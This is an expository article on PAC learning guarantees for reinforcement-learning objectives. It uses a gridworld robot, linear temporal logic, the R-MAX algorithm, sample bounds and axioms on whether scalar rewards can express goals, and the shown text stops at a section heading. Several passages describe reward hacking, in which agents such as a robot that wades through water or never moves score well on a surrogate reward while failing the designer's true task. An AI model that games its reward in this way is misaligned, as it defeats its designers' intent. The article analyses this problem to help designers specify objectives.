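# Learning guarantees for reinforcement-learning objectives beyond scalar rewards, and why surrogate rewards fail

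## What a learning guarantee promises, and for which objective

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns how to act in an environment by trying actions and observing what follows. Its designer supplies an objective, usually by assigning a numerical reward to each step and having the agent maximize the total. For the most common ways of adding up rewards, theorists have proved that certain algorithms return a way of acting that is very probably close to the best possible, after a number of steps that can be bounded before training starts. This guarantee applies only to the rewards the designer wrote down, which are often a stand-in for something the designer finds harder to state.

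### The gridworld robot

Yang (2025) uses a small grid to illustrate the problem in *On the Learnability of General Reinforcement-learning Objectives*, an MIT doctoral thesis. A robot starts in the upper left corner. Some tiles are water, one holds a flag, and the designer wants the robot to reach the flag without stepping on water. At each step the robot can stay where it is or try to move to a neighbouring tile. When it tries to move, it slips with probability 0.1 and slides in one of the compass directions.

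The standard model of such a setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states (here the tiles), a finite set of actions (the moves, plus staying put), a starting state, and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. These transition probabilities are called the environment's dynamics, and the learner does not know them. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on either the current state alone or the whole history so far. Running a policy in an MDP produces a trajectory, which is an infinite sequence of states and actions. Because of the slips, the same policy produces different trajectories on different runs, so a policy and an MDP together determine a probability distribution over trajectories.

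An objective is a function that assigns a number to each trajectory, and the value of a policy is the expected number. For the robot, the true objective (what the designer wants) assigns 1 to a trajectory that reaches the flag and never touches water, and 0 to any other. The value of a policy is therefore its probability of success.

Standard practice is to give the algorithm something else. The designer picks a positive reward for reaching the flag and a negative reward for each step on water, and asks for the largest discounted sum

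R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

where sₜ is the state at step t, R(s) is the reward in state s and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Reward of this kind is scalar: one number per step, which depends only on the current state (or state and action) and takes no account of what happened earlier. The discounted sum is also a function of trajectories, so it is an objective in its own right. It just isn't the one the designer had in mind. It is a surrogate, an objective that the algorithm optimises in place of the true one.

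Yang plots the probability of doing the real task, reaching the flag without entering the water, against the size of the water penalty. The probability is close to zero at both ends of the plot. With a mild penalty, the robot wades because the short route through the water brings the flag's reward sooner. With a penalty near −10, the robot stays on its starting tile forever because that is the only sure way to avoid slipping into the water. The probability is highest for penalties between about −4 and −0.5, and the range that works differs between γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.9.

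An example with invented numbers shows both failures. Suppose reaching the flag gives a reward of 1, once. A wet route crosses one water tile at step 2 and reaches the flag at step 4, while a dry route takes 10 steps. Without slips, at γ = 0.9, the dry route is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and the wet route is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 minus 0.81 times the penalty, so the wet route is better unless the penalty exceeds about 0.38. At γ = 0.8, that threshold rises to about 0.47. A penalty of 0.4 therefore keeps the robot dry at γ = 0.9 but sends it through the water at γ = 0.8. If slips on the dry route add an average of 0.1 discounted steps on water, then at γ = 0.9 any penalty above roughly 3.5 makes that route worth less than standing still, which scores 0.

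### Why the designer cannot work out the penalty in advance

The right penalty depends on how often the robot slips and where it lands when it does, but people use reinforcement learning when they don't know these dynamics. Yang calls this problem insurmountable in practice. That seems too strong on the evidence of the grid alone, because the range from −4 to −0.5 is wide and a guess of −1 would have worked.

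*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) gives a starker case, in which an agent chooses once between two actions. The first action takes the agent through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. The second usually leads to the goal without entering a bad state, but with slip probability p it puts the agent in a bad state it can never leave. The task is to reach the goal without ever entering a bad state, so the first action succeeds with probability 0 and the second with probability 1 − p. The second action is therefore better for every p below 1.

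Let the goal pay 1 and each step in a bad state cost r. Working through the discounted sums, the second action scores higher exactly when

r · (1 − p/(1 − γ)) > γp.

With γ = 0.8 and p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. With p = 0.3 the bracket is negative, and no positive penalty produces the right choice. (Littman and colleagues point out that a negative penalty would work, but it would reward the agent for bumping into things.) This happens because a scalar reward counts visits, whereas the task is to make none, and one visit fails it just as many do. Staying in the trap forever incurs the same discounted penalty as 1/(1 − γ) immediate visits, which is 5 at γ = 0.8. Once the chance of the trap reaches one in five, a single certain visit therefore scores at least as well as risking the trap. Raising γ to 0.9 doubles the trap's penalty to that of 10 visits, and then no positive penalty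 works even with a slip probability of 0.1.

A designer could train the robot, see what it does, adjust the penalty and train again, as people do in practice. Littman and colleagues object that repeated rounds of learning in the target environment undermine the purpose of having the agent learn on its own. A second difficulty matters more for guarantees. To tell a good penalty from a bad one, the designer has to measure how often the robot does the real task, and so has to specify the true objective anyway.

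When a policy scores well on the surrogate but badly on the true objective, this is usually called reward hacking. The robot that wades to the flag fits the everyday sense of the phrase. The robot that never moves also meets the definition, even though its behavior looks more like caution than exploitation.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in what they apply to. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. A surrogate can therefore be hackable even if no algorithm ever finds the policy it wrongly ranks higher. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving. It occurs when the policy that optimises the surrogate earns less true reward than the base policy does. For example, if the base policy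 were a hand-written controller that got the robot to the flag dry six times in ten, a trained robot that stood in its corner would count as reward hacking.

### The PAC condition

The guarantee at issue goes by the name "probably approximately correct", or PAC. Let T be the record of N transitions that the algorithm has sampled, π(T) the policy it returns, V the value of a policy under the chosen objective, and V* the best value that policies can achieve (strictly the supremum, since no single policy need attain it). The condition is

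P( V(π(T)) ≥ V* − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

A policy that satisfies the inequality inside the brackets is ε-optimal. Its value is at most ε below the best possible, and δ is the largest allowed probability that the algorithm returns a policy that isn't ε-optimal. The outer probability is over which slips turn up in the training sample. When the objective is itself a probability of success, the outer probability is easy to confuse with the one inside V. Suppose the best possible policy gets the robot to the flag dry 90% of the time, and the designer asks for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. Then in at least 99 of 100 training runs, on average, the algorithm must return a policy that succeeds at least 85% of the time.

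An objective is PAC-learnable when a single algorithm meets this condition in every environment and for every ε and δ the designer may ask for, using fewer samples than a bound of the form C(1/ε, 1/δ, |S|, |A|), where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) instead states that for every environment there exists an algorithm. Read literally, that would allow a different algorithm for each environment, with the right answer built in, so the sensible reading is that one algorithm must work for all environments.

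C leaves out the transition probabilities so that the designer can calculate the bound and use it to decide when to stop collecting data. If the bound depended on the slip probability or the chance of the rarest transition on the grid, the designer could not calculate it, because the learner does not know those values. An algorithm might then need a thousand samples in one environment and a billion in another that looks identical after the first thousand, and nobody would know which environment they were in. Yang and colleagues therefore allow C to depend only on quantities that an algorithm has under the standard assumptions. These can include the objective's own parameters, since the designer chose them, so C may differ from one objective to the next. For example, a discount factor close to 1 can raise the bound.

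This restriction matters in practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) notes that PAC guarantees for logical objectives depend on quantities that are typically unknown, such as the smallest nonzero transition probability or the mixing time (roughly, how long the process takes to forget where it started).

The definition is lenient about C. Many authors also require C to be a polynomial, so that learning is efficient, not just possible. Yang and colleagues drop that requirement to isolate the more basic question of whether learning is possible at all. If an objective fails their test, no finite number of samples calculated in advance from the permitted quantities is enough to guarantee learning.

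*Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Strehl, Li and Littman, 2009) uses "PAC-MDP" for a different guarantee, which bounds the number of mistakes. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm acts worse than ε-optimally on at most a polynomial number of steps, but those steps may come at any time, even years into operation. Under the version above, the algorithm makes its mistakes in a learning phase and then outputs a policy, which suits a designer who plans to train first and deploy afterwards. A convergence guarantee is weaker than both. It ensures that the policy's value approaches the optimum as training continues indefinitely, but on its own it doesn't bound how far the policy is from optimal at any given time.

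The PAC condition doesn't depend on what the designer wanted. Discounted reward is PAC-learnable, and R-MAX is a well-known algorithm with the guarantee. On the grid with a water penalty of −10 and a small enough ε, R-MAX will very probably return a near-optimal policy, but that policy leaves the robot in the corner. More data or a smaller ε won't help, because ε measures how far the policy is from optimal in surrogate reward.

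### What the learner may sample

A guarantee also depends on how the algorithm gets its data. With a generative model, the algorithm can choose any state and action and receive a sampled next state. A simulator that can start from any position allows this. For example, the designer can place the simulated robot on the tile beside the water a thousand times and count how often it slips. Yang calls learning from such samples "planning with a generative model" and reserves "reinforcement learning" for the harder case, in which the agent must continue from the state its last action led to. A physical robot in unfamiliar terrain faces the harder case, because it must reach a tile on the far side of the grid before it can learn about that tile.

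In the harder case, Yang allows the agent to reset to the starting state at any time. According to Strehl and colleagues, Claude-Nicolas Fiechter gave the first proof of efficient approximate learning in 1994, for an agent with a reset action, and later algorithms such as R-MAX did not need one. They could do without resets because discounted reward is meaningful from any point onward, even for a robot that has just stepped out of the water. Under the objective "never step on water", that robot has already failed, and all its later actions are equally worthless. For general objectives, the value is an expectation over trajectories from the initial state, so the agent needs to be able to return there and try again.

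An algorithm with a generative model can simulate one without by requesting samples only along a path. So anything that can be learned by acting in the environment can also be learned with a generative model, as the web page *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* notes of the results it lists. It also follows that if no algorithm can learn an objective even when it can sample from any state, then none can learn it by acting in the environment and resetting.

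### Writing the task as a formula

If the surrogate is the problem, an obvious remedy is to state the true objective directly. One language for this is linear temporal logic, or LTL, which computer scientists first used to specify how hardware and software should behave. A formula starts from simple propositions about the current state, such as "goal" and "water", joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬), and adds operators for time:

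- F φ (eventually): φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ (always): φ holds now and at every later step.
- X φ (next): φ holds at the next step.

The robot's task becomes F goal ∧ G ¬water. The objective is 1 for a trajectory that satisfies the formula and 0 for one that violates it, so a policy's value is its probability of satisfying the formula. A separate labelling function records which tiles count as "goal" and which as "water", so the formula can stay the same on a bigger grid or one with more ice, where a penalty of −1 might no longer work.

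Even here, the designer must choose between formulas that the English sentence doesn't distinguish. F goal ∧ G ¬water forbids water forever, even after the robot reaches the flag. A fourth operator, U (until), allows the looser formula ¬water U goal, which forbids water only on the way to the flag. Littman and colleagues use a formula of this form in their example. On Yang's grid, the two formulas have the same best policies as far as the flag, because the robot can stop there and standing still is safe. If the robot had to keep moving, the best policies could differ greatly.

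A version of the task with a deadline requires the robot to reach the flag within 15 steps without stepping on water. LTL can express this with X as the only temporal operator. For example, "goal within two steps" is goal ∨ X goal ∨ X X goal, and the 15-step formula extends this pattern and adds a matching chain of conditions for the water. The formula is long, but its truth is settled after 15 steps, whatever the robot does next. Such formulas are called finitary. In contrast, a robot that satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬water never reaches a step at which the formula's truth is settled. Even after a million steps, a robot that hasn't reached the flag may still reach it, and one that has avoided water may still step on it.

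Yang, Michael Littman and Michael Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. The 15-step task is therefore PAC-learnable, but the open-ended one is not, even for an algorithm with a generative model.

Adding the deadline is right only if the task really has one. If the robot's battery lasts 15 steps, the 15-step formula is the true objective. If the designer doesn't care how long the walk takes, the deadline is another surrogate and can fail like the others. For example, when the safe route takes 20 steps, a policy that takes a faster route along the water's edge scores higher under the 15-step formula than one that takes the safe route.

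A designer who wants a guarantee for the real task first writes the objective as a function of trajectories, in LTL or another form, and then tests whether any algorithm can PAC-learn it. If none can, as with F goal ∧ G ¬water, the designer can assume something about the environment, such as a lower bound on the transition probabilities, or use a surrogate that is PAC-learnable. Using a surrogate also requires a bound on how much true value a policy can lose while remaining near-optimal for the surrogate. Such bounds rest on their own assumptions and may be loose, so someone still has to monitor how the trained robot behaves near the water.

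## Computing the guarantee for a scalar reward

When the objective is a scalar reward, a designer can calculate a sufficient number of samples before training starts, without knowing how slippery the grid is. This is possible because late rewards hardly count, so the learner only needs a model of the environment that predicts well over a limited horizon, and it can build one from a finite number of observations.

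### Why a limited horizon is enough

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1. Everything the robot collects from step H onward then adds at most

γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ)

to the discounted sum. With γ = 0.9, this tail drops below 0.1 once H reaches 44. With γ = 0.99, it takes 688 steps. Two policies that behave identically for that long have values within 0.1 of each other, whatever they do afterwards. Finite-horizon reward, which adds up the first H rewards and then stops, has no tail at all. Yang describes this as the folklore explanation of why both kinds of reward are PAC-learnable: they effectively end after a while.

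The cutoff depends only on γ and ε, which the designer chose. "Eventually reach the flag" has no such cutoff.

### From model error to value error

The learner estimates the transition probabilities by counting. If the robot tries to move right from some tile 1,000 times and slips 110 times, it estimates the slip probability at 0.11, when the true figure is 0.1. The simulation lemma bounds the resulting error in value. The lemma comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), and most later proofs of this kind use some version of it.

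For each state-action pair, measure the error as the amount of probability one would have to move to turn the estimated distribution over next states into the true one. Let d be the largest such amount over all pairs. If the model has the rewards right, then for every policy

|V(model) − V(real)| ≤ γd/(1 − γ)².

The proof replaces the real environment with the model one step at a time. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) applied the same technique to average reward over a fixed number of steps. In each intermediate run, the model generates the first i transitions and the real environment generates the rest. Raising i by one changes how a single transition is generated, which sends the robot to the wrong place with probability at most d. The robot then loses at most 1/(1 − γ), the most reward it could still collect. Discounting these losses and adding them up over all steps gives the bound.

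In the example, d is 0.01, so at γ = 0.9 the values in the model could be off by as much as 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 10. Reducing this maximum error to 0.1 requires d to be about 0.0011, or about 0.00001 at γ = 0.99.

Because the lemma holds for all policies at once, the learner can safely plan inside the model. Suppose the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most ε. The best policy may look up to ε worse in the model than it is, and the policy that looks best may look up to ε better than it is, so the true value of the policy that looks best is at most 2ε below that of the best policy. With a generative model, the learner therefore has a complete algorithm, which is to sample every state-action pair often enough, build the model and plan in it. An agent that has to walk from tile to tile also needs a way to decide where to collect samples.

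### How R-MAX explores

R-MAX solves this with deliberate optimism. The version for discounted reward, which Strehl and colleagues analyse, works as follows.

1. Mark every state-action pair as unknown. In the model, taking an unknown pair pays the largest possible reward forever, so its value is 1/(1 − γ).
2. Compute the best policy in this model and follow it.
3. After each action, record the reward and the next state. Once the agent has tried a pair m times, mark it as known and give it the observed average reward and transition frequencies.
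4. Recompute the best policy and carry on.

At first the robot has no reason to prefer any action. Once it knows the area around its starting tile, the computed policy heads for unknown pairs it can reach, because the model overrates them and they look better than what the robot has already found. The robot explores this way without a separate exploration mode in the algorithm.

Until the robot has tried a pair m times, the model assigns it the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), even if the pair leads into water and the first few tries earned low rewards. The guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot gets wet while learning. Strehl and colleagues let the designer replace 1/(1 − γ) with an initial estimate for each pair, as long as the estimate is not below the pair's true value. With high probability, the agent never tries a pair whose initial estimate is more than ε below the best value available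 in that state. A designer who can safely rule out some water moves can therefore keep the robot from trying them.

### Why each stretch is near-optimal or informative

At any given moment, R-MAX is following a policy that has some probability p of reaching an unknown pair within the horizon. The policy's value in the model is at least about as high as the true optimum, because the model never underestimates unknown pairs and is accurate on known ones. The model and the real environment behave almost identically until the agent reaches an unknown pair, so the policy's real value is below its value in the model by at most about p times the largest possible value.

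Strehl and colleagues set a threshold for p of ε(1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. When p is below the threshold, the agent's behavior is within 4ε of optimal. Otherwise, the agent has at least a one in 200 chance of making an observation it needs before the horizon ends. It can make at most m|S||A| such observations before every state-action pair is known, so with high probability the number of steps on which p reaches the threshold is limited, and the designer can calculate that limit.

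The agent doesn't need to know which kind of stretch it is in. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this "implicit explore or exploit". It also let them cover games in which an opponent influences the next state, because the opponent can keep the agent away from unknown pairs only by keeping it among known ones, where the model's predictions are right.

Fiechter's 1994 proof needs a reset action. Kearns and Singh removed that requirement with E³, an algorithm that explicitly decides whether to explore or exploit. They also showed that every algorithm needs a minimum number of actions that depends on the horizon. Brafman and Tennenholtz then simplified the method with R-MAX, although their theorem concerns average reward and depends on a mixing time. In 2003 Sham Kakade analysed R-MAX by counting the steps on which the agent acts worse than ε-optimally. Strehl and colleagues use the same count, and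 their proof avoids mixing times.

### Good final policies, few mistakes and low regret

The PAC-MDP guarantee bounds the number of badly chosen steps. Unlike the PAC condition, it doesn't limit when the last mistake happens. A designer who can reset the robot can still use such a bound to obtain a final policy. If the algorithm follows a bad policy in at most F episodes (runs from the starting state), the designer can run it for F/δ episodes and pick one of its policies at random. The chosen policy is bad with probability at most δ, plus the probability that the bound fails.

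A third guarantee bounds regret, the total shortfall from the optimum over all episodes so far. A regret of 100 after 10,000 episodes could mean a loss of 0.01 in every episode or a loss of 1 in each of 100 episodes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017), in *Unifying PAC and Regret*, object to this ambiguity in medical settings, where many mild side effects and a few severe complications can produce the same total. Regret bounds also grow with the number of episodes, so an algorithm with the best possible regret may keep making serious mistakes indefinitely, though less and less often. By contrast, a bound on the number of mistakes ignores losses smaller than ε, and many algorithms with such a bound stop improving once they reach that level.

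Dann and colleagues proved that no algorithm can have both a finite bound on mistakes, for small ε, and an expected regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. For example, in an environment with one state and two actions, a learner can keep its expected regret low only if it keeps retrying the action that looks worse, in case that action's early rewards were low by chance. If the action really is worse, each retry is a mistake, so the learner makes infinitely many mistakes.

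Their alternative is a uniform-PAC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, it limits the number of episodes with a loss above ε for every ε simultaneously. An algorithm with this property converges to optimal behavior with the same probability and meets the ordinary mistake bound at every ε. With high probability, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, whereas an ordinary mistake bound only guarantees growth no faster than the 2/3 power. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, which concerns expected regret. In the remaining δ of cases, the algorithm may settle on the wrong action permanently, which is enough to make the expected regret large.

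Even with a uniform-PAC algorithm, the designer doesn't know whether the next episode will be one of the bad ones. In *Policy Certificates* (Dann, Li and colleagues, 2018), the algorithm issues a certificate before each episode, with an upper limit on how far the current policy is from optimal and an interval for its expected total reward. The paper's ORLC algorithm gets both from data it already has. Like R-MAX, it computes an optimistic value, which is an upper limit on what any policy can achieve, and it also computes a pessimistic value for the current policy. The gap between the two values is the upper limit on how far that policy is from optimal.

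Their theory also requires the certificates to shrink. If, for every ε, an algorithm issues only a bounded number of certificates above ε, then it has a uniform-PAC bound, and therefore the mistake and regret bounds as well. To get a good final policy, the designer can train until a certificate falls below ε, then stop and keep that policy. On an easy grid, this may happen long before the worst-case number of episodes. The certificate covers only the expected reward, so a robot with a very small certificate can still have a bad run.

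### How many samples it takes

For a generative model, Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Bert Kappen established the best possible rate in 2013. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples is

|S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²).

This rate is minimax, meaning that some algorithm achieves it in every environment and no algorithm can do better in the hardest ones.

Suppose the grid has 16 tiles, the robot has five actions, and ε is 0.1. At γ = 0.9 the formula gives 8 million samples, or 100,000 for each state-action pair. At γ = 0.99 it gives 8 billion. A simulator that produces a thousand transitions per second would need a little over two hours to generate 8 million samples and about three months to generate 8 billion.

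Much of that thousandfold increase comes from holding ε at 0.1 while the scale of values grows. The largest possible value is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so an error of 0.1 goes from 1% of the scale to 0.1%. If the designer accepts an error of 1% in both cases, the number of samples at γ = 0.99 falls to 80 million. A wider range of rewards also increases the number of samples. If the reward is 1 for the flag and −4 for water, the designer has to add 4 to every reward and divide by 5 to fit the range from 0 to 1. An error of 0.1 in the original units then becomes 0.02, and the number of samples rises by a factor of 25.

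With the simulation lemma alone, the guarantee requires sampling until every next-state distribution is accurate. This takes about |S|²|A|/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, or 1.3 billion at γ = 0.9, which is 160 times the minimax rate. A factor of 16 comes from estimating whole distributions when planning requires only the average value of the next state. The remaining factor of 10 comes from assuming that every error has the largest possible effect.

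For an agent that walks, Strehl and colleagues' bound for R-MAX is higher again, at |S|²|A|/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶) badly chosen steps. On the same grid this is about 1.3 trillion, or 40 years at a thousand steps per second. The extra factor of 1,000 covers the worst case, in which the agent goes through many stretches for each useful observation. Strehl and colleagues also analyse Delayed Q-learning, which stores a value for each pair and no model. At this γ and ε, its bound, |S||A|/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸), is lower than R-MAX's only on grids with more than about 1,000 tiles. They caution that such worst-case bounds can be far too conservative for environments found in practice. The bounds are also upper limits from particular proofs, so 40 years is not an estimate of how long R-MAX would take.

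Finite-horizon bounds usually count episodes. ORLC needs about |S||A|H²/ε² + |S|²|A|H³/ε episodes, which Dann et al. describe as minimax-optimal up to lower-order terms. On a small grid, those lower-order terms can dominate. With 16 tiles, H = 15 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is 1.8 million episodes and the lower-order term is 43 million. The leading term is larger only when ε is below 1/240. The bound assumes that the dynamics are the same at every step of an episode. If they may change from step to step, the minimax rate is |S||A|H³/ε², which is 27 million episodes here. The rate is from *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026), a survey of results from 2018 to 2025.

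### Large state spaces

All these bounds are tabular. The learner keeps a separate entry for every state or state-action pair, and the bound grows with the number of entries. If the robot saw the grid through an 84 × 84-pixel greyscale camera with 256 shades, the number of possible images would have about 17,000 digits. The bounds would still hold, but the robot could never collect the samples they require.

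Results for large state spaces replace |S||A| with some measure of the environment's complexity. In a linear MDP, for example, each state-action pair has d known features, and the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of them. Steier gives a rate of d³H⁴/ε² episodes, which does not depend on |S|. Even where the linear assumption holds, this rate is lower than the tabular one only in fairly large environments. With 20 features and H = 15, there must be more than 120,000 state-action pairs, which for the robot means a grid of more than 24,000 tiles.

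More general measures, such as the Bellman-Eluder dimension, allow richer classes of functions but have their own conditions. They often require Bellman completeness, which means that planning one step back from any value function in the learner's class must give a function that is also in the class. Steier notes that people can rarely check this in practice, and lists guarantees for over-parameterized models under checkable conditions as an open problem. Learning from a fixed dataset also requires the data to cover the states that a good policy would visit. If the data miss some of those states entirely, more data of the same kind won't help without further assumptions.

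Tabular bounds do not cover deep networks. A network has no separate entry for each state, so an update after one observation also changes its estimates for states the agent has never visited, and the counting argument behind R-MAX no longer applies. A designer also cannot use the linear rate by treating the network's last layer as a set of features. Steier warns that this violates the assumption behind the rate and can create misleading confidence. The survey suggests fitting value functions to data from a random policy and checking whether the errors on held-out data grow with the horizon. Growing errors show that the features are inadequate, but small errors are weaker evidence that they are adequate, because a random policy may never reach the states where a trained one spends most of its time.

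## Checking whether a scalar reward can express the objective

If a scalar reward ranks policies exactly as the true objective does, the designer can train on it without losing anything. It therefore makes sense to check whether such a reward exists before asking how much damage a surrogate might do.

### The reward hypothesis

Many researchers have assumed that a scalar reward can express any objective. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, from 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a scalar reward. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed more broadly that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximize reward. Peter Vamplew and co-authors replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*.

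The robot's designer needs only Sutton's claim about what a reward can express. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that whether this claim is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) propose defining a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a finite record of observations and actions. For example, the designer may prefer reaching the flag dry nine times in ten to staying in the corner. The preferences are defined without reference to the environment, which only determines which distributions the robot can bring about.

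Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, can represent the preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

### Four axioms about preferences

Completeness requires the designer to rank any two distributions or be indifferent between them. Suppose one route disturbs nesting birds and another wears out the robot, and the designer can't say which is worse. If the designer were indifferent, making one route slightly shorter would settle the choice. If the designer still can't choose after that change, the preferences are incomplete. A reward function would assign a number to each route anyway, which forces a ranking or a tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to rule out goals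 with incomparable values.

Transitivity rules out cycles, which can arise when a designer compares routes two at a time and picks the one that wins on more criteria. Suppose three routes rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on speed; B, C, A on energy use; and C, A, B on noise. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two criteria to one, and no assignment of numbers to the routes can reproduce these preferences.

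Independence says that if the designer prefers A to B, then mixing both with the same chance of some third outcome must not change the preference. Limits on averages break this axiom. Suppose the designer wants the robot to reach the flag as often as possible, provided that it enters the water on at most one run in ten. Policy A always reaches the flag but enters the water on two runs in ten, so the designer prefers policy B, which stays in the corner. Now toss a coin before each run, and on heads make the robot stay in the corner whichever policy it has. With A on tails, the robot reaches the flag half the time and gets wet on one run in ten, which is allowed. With B it never reaches the flag, so the preference flips. The trouble is that whether a wet run is acceptable depends on how often other runs are wet, and a reward computed from one run has no access to that. (Several objectives about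 risk or competing goals conflict with independence too.)

Continuity requires that if the designer prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be reaching the flag dry, B staying in the corner, and C falling in the water. A designer who gives absolute priority to staying dry prefers B to every gamble with any chance of C. Without that chance, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. So no gamble is exactly as good as B, whereas any finite penalty for water implies that one is. In a single known environment, a large enough penalty may still produce the right policy.

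When all four axioms hold, there is a function u that assigns each history a number, and the designer prefers whichever distribution has the higher average u. A designer who scores each trajectory and judges policies by their expected score, as in the objectives used so far, has effectively accepted these axioms already.

Bowling and colleagues note that this is enough if the reward may depend on the whole history. When the reward at each step is the change in u, the rewards add up to u. For "reach the flag and never touch water", the robot gets a reward of 1 when it first reaches the flag without having touched water, and a reward of −1 if it later touches water. But in general, computing such a reward requires a complete record of the past.

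### The axiom that removes history

The fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference, makes the record unnecessary. Write t·h for the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The axiom requires a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 for each step t, such that for any two distributions A and B over histories

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B)).

Starting with t may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order or create a difference where there was none. (Bowling and colleagues state the axiom purely in terms of preferences. With γ(t) = 1, for instance, the designer faces a coin toss between two histories and doesn't care which of them gets the extra step t.) Setting the value of the empty history to 0, the five axioms together are equivalent to

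u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

which is a sum of scalar rewards with a discount factor that may differ from step to step.

That flexibility lets a scalar reward exactly express the looser version of the robot's task, ¬water U goal, which only forbids water on the way to the flag. Let r be 1 at the flag and 0 everywhere else, and let γ be 0 at the flag and on water and 1 everywhere else. The sum is then 1 if the robot reaches the flag before any water, and 0 otherwise. In practice, this means ending the episode at the flag or the first water tile, with no discounting or penalty. This approach also gives the right answer in Littman and colleagues' example of the trap, where the action that passes through the bad state now scores 0 and the other scores 1 − p.

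Even if a reward expresses the objective exactly, an algorithm may not be able to learn it with a guarantee. The sample bounds for discounted reward require a fixed γ below 1, and here γ is 1 for as long as the robot keeps walking.

The stricter task, F goal ∧ G ¬water, fails the fifth axiom. A one-step history on a water tile and a one-step history on a dry tile are both worth 0, because neither includes the flag. Adding a visit to the flag before each makes the dry history worth 1 but leaves the wet one at 0. The difference between their values therefore goes from 0 to 1, and multiplying 0 by any factor can't produce 1.

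### A task that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, ask a more practical version of the question. They fix an environment with a finite number of states and a discount factor, and let the designer describe the task in one of three ways:

- a set of acceptable policies, which must all score higher than every other policy (and, in the standard version, equally well);
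- a partial ordering of policies, such as "these are excellent, those are tolerable, that one is dangerous";
- a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length.

For each kind, they show that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. Suppose a robot paints two posts, first the left and then the right, and the designer wants one red and one blue but doesn't mind which is which. The state records only which post the robot is at.

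A Markov reward assigns four numbers to this task. Painting the left post earns a for red and b for blue, and painting the right post earns c for red and d for blue. The four possible runs score as follows.

| Left post | Right post | Acceptable? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | yes | a + γd |
| blue | red | yes | b + γc |
| red | red | no | a + γc |
| blue | blue | no | b + γd |

The two acceptable scores add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards and γ can therefore make both acceptable runs score higher than both unacceptable ones. If the designer makes both acceptable runs optimal, all four runs tie. The designer prefers a blue right post after a red left one, and a red right post after a blue left one. This reversal violates the fifth axiom, so a discount factor that varies from step to step doesn't help either.

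Rewarding one acceptable order, say red and then blue, works only if the paint sprayer is reliable. If the sprayer produces blue when the robot selects red for the first post, the robot will paint the second post blue as well, because the reward at that post is higher for blue.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives an exact condition for when a Markov reward can make a given set of policies, and no others, optimal. Each state must have a list of allowed actions, and the set must consist of all the policies that choose only from these lists. "Paint the two posts different colours" fails this condition because both colours would have to be on the list for each post, which would also allow two red posts. "Always go in the same direction" fails too, because the lists would also allow a policy that goes left on some tiles and up on others.

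Abel and colleagues give a second type of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in what they do in a state the agent never reaches, and the designer accepts just one of them. Bowling and colleagues don't count this as a goal, since both policies produce the same histories. That seems right for the robot's designer, who cares only about what the robot does.

A scalar reward can express some tasks only if acceptable policies are allowed to score differently. If the designer wants at least one red post, a reward for each red post gives the three acceptable runs higher scores than the unacceptable one. But it also scores two red posts higher than one, a preference the designer never stated.

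To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no Markov reward that could express them, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Designers don't choose tasks at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often real tasks lack such a reward, but they show that the problem isn't confined to specially built examples.

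### Finding the reward or showing there is none

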